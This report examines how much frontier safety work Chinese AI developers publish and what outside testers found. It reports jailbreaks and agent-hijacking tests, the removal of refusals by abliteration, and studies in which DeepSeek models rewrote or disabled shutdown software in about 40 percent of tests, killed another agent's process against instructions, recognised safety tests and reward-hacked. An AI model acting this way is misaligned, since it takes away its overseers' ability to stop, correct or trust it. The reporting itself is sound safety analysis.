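# Why Chinese AI Developers Have Put Engineering Before Safety, and How Racing Affects Safety Work

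## Who builds advanced AI in China, and what does "safety" mean there?

Dozens of Chinese companies train their own large AI models. In late 2026, the nine leading ones are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. Their models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the best are some months behind those of the three American leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese companies have published much less than those three about the severe harm their models might do, such as helping someone build a weapon or mount a large cyberattack. Work to prevent such harm is called frontier safety. Comparing the two countries' frontier safety work takes some care, because the Chinese word for "safety" also covers a good deal that an American safety researcher would call censorship or IT security.

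### The nine developers and their money

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were large internet companies long before they trained language models, and they can pay for the models with revenue from shopping, advertising, games, cloud computing and search. Alibaba's model family is Qwen, Tencent's is Hunyuan and Baidu's is Ernie. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has the chatbot Doubao and the video generator Seedance.

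The other five are startups, and in 2026 all of them raised money from outside investors or the stock market. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) traces DeepSeek to a side project at a hedge fund. The company took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion on unusual terms. Commercial investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, while a state-backed national AI fund got voting rights and no lock-up, according to *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (China Money Network, 2026). *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the largest outside backers included Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, invested enough to keep control.

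Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, set out in the summer to raise one or two billion US dollars and raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January. Zhipu installs models on the premises of government bodies and companies, while MiniMax relies on consumers and foreign markets. A Chinese finance column, 节点财经's *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), put their market values in June at nearly HK$500 billion and HK$150 billion, respectively. In July Zhipu sought another HK$31.4 billion from shareholders, according to Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*.

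StepFun is the least known abroad of the nine. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice-president, founded it in Shanghai in 2023. Its business is putting models in other companies' hardware, and it says they run in 42 million phones and cars. It raised more than 5 billion yuan in January and nearly $2.5 billion in May, and in June it was preparing to list in Hong Kong. Its backers have included Tencent and a Shanghai state investment company (智东西, *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元*, 2026).

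Tencent builds its own models and also holds stakes in two of its rivals, and there is public money in several places. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* described company records listing two state-owned carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, among DeepSeek's newer investors. The startups therefore answer to a mix of founders, rivals, public funds and, increasingly, ordinary shareholders, though this does not make them arms of the state.

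Besides these nine developers, Gul counts Huawei, Xiaomi and others, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. He sees the frontier in the United States as a contest among only three companies.

### Where their models stand

Moonshot leads the Chinese group by a wide margin over DeepSeek and Zhipu. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one Intelligence Index. In the version launched on October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 each scored 32, below the 36 of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The American companies then released stronger models. In early December, Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*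 ("Why are American models ahead again?"), listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 62. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model, was twelfth at 47.

Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, ranked third in the world in July but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put China's AI gap with the US at 6 percent in June, a record low, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In early October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

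Much of the change came from the tests. Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index, adding long software and research tasks and basing 60 percent of it on private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot train on. The best open-weight model, which was Chinese, trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one. Qi, who runs an AI business, thinks the new version is fair because what matters now is whether a model can work alone for a long time on something hard. The new version is probably also a better guide to danger, since a serious cyberattack is also a long computer task.

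Estimates of the gap in months are steadier. The research group Epoch AI has found the best Chinese models about seven months behind on average, and at times only about four. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind, based on tests in April 2026 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In some fields, a Chinese developer is at or near the front. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model on one of the index's coding tests in October, and Seedance is among the world's strongest video generators.

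Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run and alter the models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) notes that Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now publishes some of its best. The companies have business reasons for doing this, but once the weights are published, nobody can recall them or see what strangers do with them. Any staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps with safety checks between them, therefore has to happen before publication.

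### Three things called *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". *Rengong zhineng anquan*, "AI safety", can therefore refer to censorship, hacking or machines that escape human control, and officials often don't distinguish between them. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on the threats AI poses to China. According to ABC News, he listed cyberattacks, data leaks, governance problems and threats to political and ideological security, and named Claude and GPT as tools that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws.

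Chinese law stresses content security more than any other part of AI safety. Content security means keeping a model's output free of material that is illegal or politically forbidden in China. In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, reviewed the official standard for it. The standard lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Some of these risks would appear on any country's list. A developer must satisfy the internet regulator on all these requirements before it can legally launch a model to the public, so every company with a public chatbot in China has people working on content security.

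Ordinary product and cyber security is the work any software company does to protect users' data, keep intruders out of its servers, and prevent its service from breaking or being manipulated. It covers attacks on the model, but not attacks carried out with the model's help, which belong to frontier safety once they become severe.

In frontier safety, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. This worries safety researchers because each round could leave less time to check the one before. Qi points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it has fully automated this process; people still choose the direction and judge the results. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause, or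 help someone cause, a specified severe harm. Developers who run such tests often report them in a system card, a document published with a model that describes how they tested it and what risks they found.

Because one word covers all this, outsiders disagree about what Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, signed a set of commitments on *anquan*, translated in the official English version as "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took the pledge as a sign that developers in both countries agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. Colville doubts this because ten of the 17 also contributed to the content standard. He infers that they meant the word roughly as it is used there, with political security first. His evidence is good on what the word usually covers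 in official texts, but it cannot show what the companies' engineers had in mind. The two readings are also compatible, since a company may sign with both censorship and catastrophe in mind and then spend its money on whichever one the regulator checks.

### One model, two kinds of test

Zhipu's GLM-4.5, a model from 2025, shows how much the tests can differ. It gave Colville two answers that count as good for content security. He first asked it, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's far west. In a set of sample questions sold as a companion to the standard, that subject counts as a threat to national unity. GLM-4.5 named no programs and replied with a stock statement about the government's efforts to protect the culture of every ethnic group. When he asked it a question from the set about democratization in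 Taiwan, it denied that any such process existed.

These answers don't show whether GLM-4.5 could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. To test that, a tester has to give the model a task and tools and see how far it gets, preferably after removing its tendency to refuse, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to do the same. A question bank checks what a model is willing to say, so Zhipu could have passed every item without measuring what the model could do. The answers also don't show whether the company ran capability tests privately.

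In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes measured the hacking ability of a later Chinese model, Kimi K3. In one test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model receives a known software flaw and must build a working attack on it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). That gap was much wider than the general rankings from the same month suggested, which is a reason to test dangerous abilities directly rather than guess at them from a model's overall standing.

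### Engineering goals

An engineering goal is something a developer can measure and improve in its product: capability, cost per token (the unit of text, often part of a word, that providers charge for), speed, reliability, and adoption (how many people and companies use the model). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products, while American companies talk more about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental work. Chinese developers put much of their effort into doing more with fewer chips. Alibaba and Moonshot, for instance, store a model's numbers at lower precision, which can halve the memory it needs with little loss of quality.

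The contrast has exceptions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, talks about AGI, and *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was still pursuing it. Chinese developers are also no longer the only ones offering low-cost models. Among the ten best models in October, Artificial Analysis found that the cheapest was an OpenAI model, at $0.96 per task, and the most expensive was an Anthropic model, at $13.04.

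Some engineering goals overlap with safety. A company whose models run in cars and phones needs them to follow instructions, flag questions they can't answer and resist hijacking, and customers will pay for all of that. This work also reduces some frontier risks, because a failure to follow instructions that causes minor trouble in a small task could be disastrous in a large one. It does not address the danger from a model that does exactly what a malicious user wants. For example, a model that finds software bugs is valuable to programmers, but also to criminals breaking into computer systems.

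For Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot took cyber-related data out of training while trying to keep the model's general coding skill. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that the company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot had no reason to do this for the sake of capability, cost, speed or reliability. It might have had a reason to do it for adoption, if customers or governments had begun to shun open models that hack too well.

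## How much safety testing have Chinese developers published?

Chinese developers have published very little safety testing. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published a review of 857 models that the nine leading companies had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models had a result at or before launch, and the researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story.

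Figures like these don't prove that the companies didn't test their models or that the models are unsafe. Those claims need separate evidence. Since late 2025, governments and independent groups have provided some of that evidence by testing a number of Chinese models and publishing the results.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

*Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, a SemiAnalysis report, counted a release only if the researchers could match a published safety-test result to that specific model. A company-wide safety policy would not be enough. Besides the 31 matches and 813 blanks, there were 13 other releases, whose developers presumably published something about safety but no result that the researchers could match.

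Any result counts under this rule, however thin it is. A long study of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would count once, and a single score for refusing illegal requests would apparently count the same. Therefore, probably fewer than 31 Chinese models have a published dangerous-capability evaluation.

The total of 857 distorts the picture in the other direction, because SemiAnalysis counted every variant of each model. It works out at about 95 releases per company, or a dozen a month across the nine, which is faster than anyone builds new frontier models. Developers often release a model in several sizes, with separate versions for chat, code or images, and the small ones can usually do much less harm than the large one. A company that released eight sizes and published a thorough test of only the biggest would be counted as having tested one release in eight.

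Counting variants also makes it hard to compare the companies. The five startups had results for 20 of 317 releases (6.3 percent), and the four large internet companies had them for 11 of 540 (2 percent). The startups may be more open, but the large companies also released about twice as many models each. If the extra models were mostly small variants, the percentages would differ even if both groups were equally open.

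Nine launch-day results is very few by any method of counting. It works out to an average of one safety test per company, published alongside a flagship model, in more than five years.

The dates covered also affect the count. It includes models from 2021 and 2022, when system cards were rare in any country, and stops in mid-September 2026, before Moonshot described how it had limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

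### The American comparison

Nobody seems to have counted American releases by the same rule, so the 3.6 percent can't be compared with an American figure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish system cards with their main models, so they would surely score much higher. They probably wouldn't reach 100 percent, because they also release small and specialized models. Including Meta and xAI would probably lower the American figure.

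Two indices grade American and Chinese companies on the same scale. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies Meta and xAI received grades in the D range, as did the Chinese companies Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

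Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, from the same month, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. DeepSeek scored 32, about level with Meta's 31, and Alibaba scored 26, well above xAI's 14.

The safety index shows a wide gap between three American companies and everyone else, including two well-funded American companies. OpenAI and DeepSeek score almost the same in the transparency index, partly because it also gives credit for openness about matters such as training data, which have little to do with severe harm. A developer can be open about how it built a model without ever testing whether the model can write a cyberattack on a power company. Both sets of grades are a year old, and neither index can give much credit for unpublished work.

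### Could the companies have tested in private?

A former US State Department official asserts in the law and national security journal Just Security that American developers test rigorously and publish extensively, and that Chinese developers do neither. The claim about publishing is fair if "American" means the three leaders. The release count can't support the claim about testing because, as China Economic Review notes, companies may have run tests without disclosing them.

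According to the same official, CAISI, the American government's testing center, tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results remained unpublished inside the government. Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in an August letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI was no longer publishing results on models' ability to manipulate their outputs.

Chinese companies do some testing that they don't publish, since the content-security rules require it. Whether they also test privately for severe harm is much harder to know. Their silence is some evidence that they don't, because a good result is easy to publish and might help sell the model, and these companies already publish their coding and mathematics scores. But a company with a bad result has a reason to keep quiet, especially about an open-weight model, since criminals could use a high hacking score to choose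 which model to download.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It reported no results of its own on the model's cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to agent hijacking, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in material, such as an email, that the agent reads while working for someone else.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a simulated workspace with email, a calendar and documents, and planted attacks in them. The testers used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, but none succeeded. They then had an automated system search for attacks suited to GLM-5.2. The model withstood these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models they tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

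Zhipu may have trained the model to resist hijacking and measured the result, since its customers would care about hijacking. The resistance could also be a by-product of the model's general training. The assessment can't show which explanation is right, but it shows that a model can do well on a safety test for which its developer published nothing.

### Tests by other Chinese institutions

Some Chinese institutions publish tests for severe harm. In February 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, including how an agent can go wrong as it builds up its own memory. Researchers from the laboratory and two other institutions also built PACEbench, which tests hacking on networks of several machines,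 some with real defenses. None of the seven frontier models they tested could get past those defenses, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the largest regular safety testing program. CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. A third party has therefore tested some developers' models, even if those developers published nothing themselves.

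In November 2025, CAICT published its results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated two high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable" risk. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts who described what they wanted in ordinary language got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced prompt attacks. When testers asked for malicious rewrites of existing code, the models resisted only 53.7 percent of the time.

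A body under a Chinese ministry ran these tests on Chinese models, so it would be hard to attribute the results to American rivalry. The results are more than a year old and cover only coding models, which are probably better than a general chatbot at writing attack code.

CAICT's tests have large gaps. Its own report says that Chinese evaluations focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions. The report gives loss of control a "medium-low" priority because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely soon, and it does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the authorities began building a new state-led safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) connects the benchmark with worries about data leaks and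 false answers.

Concordia AI runs a public Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The party newspaper People's Daily and a Xinhua newspaper have covered it, so frontier AI risk is evidently not a taboo subject in China. A developer that wanted to publish a test of its model's hacking skill could have followed several Chinese examples.

### What foreign testers found

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse dangerous requests, and the results depended heavily on how the request looked. The testers first asked it 30 questions about cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. They then gave it ten tasks that required building an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, over as many as 300 messages, and it refused none of them. GLM-5.2's safeguards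 would therefore have done little to stop a criminal who assigned the work without stating a motive.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. Some of that detail may have been wrong, so the result is better evidence of how readily the model answers than of how useful its answers would be.

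In July, the British and American institutes found the same weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The institutes also tested it on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. NIST says this suggests that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it access, but notes that the simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

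A model's danger depends on both its skill and its safeguards, and in mid-2026 the Chinese models were weak on both. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The top American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 was more likely to attempt an attack, but it was much less capable than an American model with its safeguards switched off.

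That margin is shrinking. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Zhipu's next model could build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and whose models come out well in the comparison, so their finding should carry less weight than CAISI's. But it fits with what CAISI found in the previous version.

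Part of the gap in safeguards between GLM-5.2 and the American models is a gap between open-weight and closed models. CAISI tested the public versions of Claude and GPT, for which the developers run extra filters on their own servers. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model without such filters, because anyone who hosts the model can do the same. An American company that published its weights would face much the same problem. Because users can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model, CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. Zhipu's own online service may block more than the version CAISI tested.

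These tests cover only part of the Chinese industry. The Chinese models on NIST's list of CAISI's work come from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, so we can't learn much from the tests about ByteDance or Tencent. The three companies also differ from each other and from Alibaba. In the spring of 2026, Neo Research, a safety-testing laboratory in Singapore, tried a three-year-old jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" on several models. It worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

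Fangcun AI, a Beijing testing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 to check whether it would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. DeepSeek gave the group no money or special access. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than earlier V4 versions in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when it was warned that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 percent. In another task, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

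The researchers attribute this to the model's drive to finish its task. It is a reliability problem as well as a safety problem, since no customer wants an agent that kills other programs to get its own work done. A developer focused on engineering might well fix such a fault for commercial reasons, if it ran the test.

### Models that notice the test

Fangcun added that the model often seemed to recognize that it was in a test, so it might act differently in normal use. Neo Research measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, with a test developed by Anthropic that places a model in a fictional scenario that threatens its goals or its continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent for awareness, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80 percent. The Chinese models had scored near zero only a few months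 before, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Chow's account supports reading these scores only as the share of cases in which a model noticed the test. The Next Web treats them as the share in which the model also changed its behavior. A model may remark that a scenario looks invented and still do what it would have done anyway. A tester would have to compare the model's behavior with and without the suspicion to show that awareness affects it. It is still reasonable to worry that it does. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, told Chow that a developer's own tests might not reflect how the model behaves after release. This applies to Anthropic's published results at least as much as to anything Zhipu or Moonshot keeps private.

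The ranking also depends on the test. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 on what seems to have been a test of ability rather than safety. Kimi K3 referred to the evaluation setup in about 61 percent of runs, compared with 28 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. It also spent a lot of effort trying to work out what a grader would want, even when there was no grader. A model could pick up that habit from training that rewards high benchmark scores, without any intention to deceive a safety tester.

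Evaluation awareness weakens some results much more than others. A model that detects that it is being tested can behave better than usual, so DeepSeek's 2 percent might be higher in real use. It could also fail a hacking test on purpose. But a model can't fake a working attack, and Kimi K3 got through the whole simulated network one time in ten, which is solid evidence of what it can do.

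## What safety work have individual Chinese developers done?

Until the summer of 2026, the leading Chinese developers had mostly signed promises about frontier safety. Between August and November, Zhipu, Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba each took a practical step, such as delaying the release of a model's weights or paying an outside tester.

### The promises of 2024

In May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to decide what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below that level, and to hold back any model they couldn't keep below it. They also agreed to publish their plans by the next summit, in February 2025.

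Zhipu seems to have published nothing by then. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, from the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026), cites a tracker that found no evidence that Zhipu had acted in any of the commitments' five key areas. Zhipu nevertheless pointed out in its investor prospectus that it was the only Chinese AI company to have signed the commitments in Seoul.

China's AI Industry Alliance, which works with the state think tank CAICT, runs the *anquan* pledge, which 17 companies signed in December 2024 and more than 20 have now signed. The signatories promised, among other things, to "vigorously advance frontier safety and security research", which is harder to check than a promise to publish a document by a set date. As of May 2026, according to Inferential Gap, the signatories had not publicly explained how they were keeping the pledge.

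That month, the newsletter also reviewed the latest technical blog, report or model card from each of eight leading Chinese developers and found no safety evaluation results in any of them. ByteDance called its Seed 2.0 document a "model card", a type of document that usually includes such results. The review covered only launch documents, so it could have missed a separate safety paper.

### Zhipu

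Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie wrote to employees on July 11, 2026, that the company planned to commit "on the order of ten billion", presumably yuan, to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to explain a neural network's internal computations in terms people can understand. If they succeeded, a developer could check a model for hidden goals directly instead of inferring them from its behavior. Skeptics argue the field has produced few practical results.

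Ten billion yuan is about $1.5 billion, more than a third of what Zhipu was then raising from shareholders. Tang was writing after a volatile week for Zhipu's shares and used the letter to justify putting long-term research ahead of revenue. He had reasons to make the plan sound grand, but a promise to spend that much on work with no obvious customer seems unlikely to please investors. He had shown an interest in the subject before. In 2024 he and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, each signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and in 2025 Tang co-wrote a paper on keeping superhuman AI under control. Inferential Gap suggests watching whether Zhipu hires many interpretability researchers.

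On August 14, Zhipu announced that it would release GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's hacking ability. Subscribers to its coding products got access at once. Selected security partners would test the model next, and then programmers would get access through an API (a connection that lets their software use a model on the company's servers). Zhipu would publish the weights once it had finished its safety tests. This appears to be the first time a Chinese developer explicitly staged a release for safety reasons, according to Inferential Gap. For GLM-5.2 in June, Zhipu had published the weights three days after the first subscribers got access, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

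Zhipu also tried to give defenders a head start. It reported that GLM-5.3 had found nearly 2,500 real software flaws, and the company kept a public record of which ones it had disclosed. It launched OpenVuln, a service that scans open-source projects for flaws and helps their maintainers fix them. On its own servers, Zhipu ran a filter and monitored the model's reasoning to catch attackers. Neither safeguard protects the published weights. For those, Zhipu relied on training the model to refuse harmful requests.

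The plan had two weaknesses. First, Zhipu indicated in its launch post that the weights would follow in two weeks, and a safety test can't do much if the release date is already fixed. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, has a better rule for its own staged releases, which is to decide whether to move to the next stage based on what it learned in the current one. Second, refusal training is easy to undo. A technique called abliteration, which takes little compute, finds the internal signals that make a model refuse and suppresses them without retraining the model. Zhipu did not state whether it would test GLM-5.3 after such tampering.

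Anthropic's September study, which got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, also measured the model's hacking skill. According to figures quoted by Willison, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of trials across 100 tasks, compared with 6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2. Zhipu had called this ability "emergent", but Inferential Gap points out that the company had added material on finding software flaws to the model's training, so it helped create the danger it then tried to contain.

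### DeepSeek

In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for hacking and the ability to copy themselves. DeepSeek did not publish the results. Inferential Gap found no safety results in the technical report for DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026.

DeepSeek then paid an outside organization, Concordia AI, to test V4 Pro and let it publish the results. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in late November and covers the version of the model released in August. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed to the fee in advance and had no right to review, change or block the findings. These terms rule out the most obvious ways for a client to improve its own results, though Concordia may still feel pressure to please DeepSeek if it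 wants more business from the company.

Concordia tested V4 Pro in five risk areas: cyberattacks, biological harm, chemical harm, manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with the version from April and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia thinks it could help people troubleshoot laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

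V4 Pro's safeguards were weaker, and its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model. Adding external guardrails, which screen its inputs and outputs, recovered between 18 and 47 points, but only on servers that run them. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that the American research group FAR.AI had already called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

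The most striking loss-of-control result was that V4 Pro, without guardrails, rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running in 40 percent of the relevant cases. With guardrails, it did so in 12 percent. Fangcun AI had found almost the same rate, 39 percent, in DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash a month earlier, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke. But Concordia AI found that V4 Pro often recognized this kind of test as a test, and warned readers to interpret the results with care. Concordia AI also found that the model had little ability to self-replicate, self-improve or act covertly over long periods, so even if it resisted shutdown in this way, it probably could not evade control for long.

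The assessment came more than three months after the model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it. Concordia also tested V4 Pro only through an API and did not alter the weights. The true worst case, in which a skilled attacker removes the model's refusals or trains it further, is probably worse than the one Concordia measured.

A recent DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes agent behavior as potentially "untrustworthy" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). DeepSeek also has methods to counter reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026, *AI Safety in China*). This is ordinary engineering, since a coding agent that fakes its test results is useless to a customer, but it is also frontier safety work, because the same behavior would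 be dangerous in an agent with more power.

### Moonshot

Moonshot was slow to react to outside criticism. In the spring of 2026, independent researchers found that Kimi K2.5 gave riskier answers than leading American models to questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Moonshot did not respond, according to Inferential Gap. In July, the company published Kimi K3's weights on schedule, although the British and American institutes had just found the model's safeguards weak.

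The license for Kimi K3 did little about misuse. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that large businesses selling access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large products must display its branding. Moonshot could use such agreements to require large hosting companies to use filters, but they wouldn't cover people who run the model privately.

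For Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data. This safeguard is more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because someone who downloads the weights can easily suppress refusals but needs suitable data, computing power and some expertise to restore a missing skill.

It is unclear how much hacking skill K3.1 Pro lacks, because its ability to write and repair software already covers much of what hacking requires. Only a hacking test on the finished model, preferably after someone has tried to restore the skill through further training, could show how far Moonshot succeeded. Willison reports that Moonshot launched the model on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. That gave outsiders 12 days to run such a test before the weights were due, compared with 11 for Kimi K3.

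### Tencent

Tencent made a similar choice for Hy4, released on November 4. It limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). The company also wanted to reduce the risk of harmful biological research, according to Chang's *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (2026). Defensive content can still help attackers, since an explanation of how to fix a flaw also shows where the flaw is. But a model trained on many repairs and few working attacks should be less useful to a criminal.

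Tencent published more about its safety work than the other companies. In its launch announcement, Tencent (2026) promised to release system cards along with the weights in the following days. The resulting card has 81 pages and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. Two safety firms, Fangcun AI and Alice, did the evaluations, and Stan reports that they worked on the model before its release. Tencent could therefore have acted on their findings before releasing the model, which DeepSeek could not do with Concordia's results.

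Tencent published the weights of a text-only preview of Hy4 on August 29, more than two months before the full release. If the preview was trained on a wider range of cyber data, the later restriction doesn't help much, because anyone who saved the preview still has it.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and the rest

Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model in the autumn and kept a more powerful version closed, according to Thorbecke. A closed model is easier to control because the developer can filter requests, cut off abusive users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

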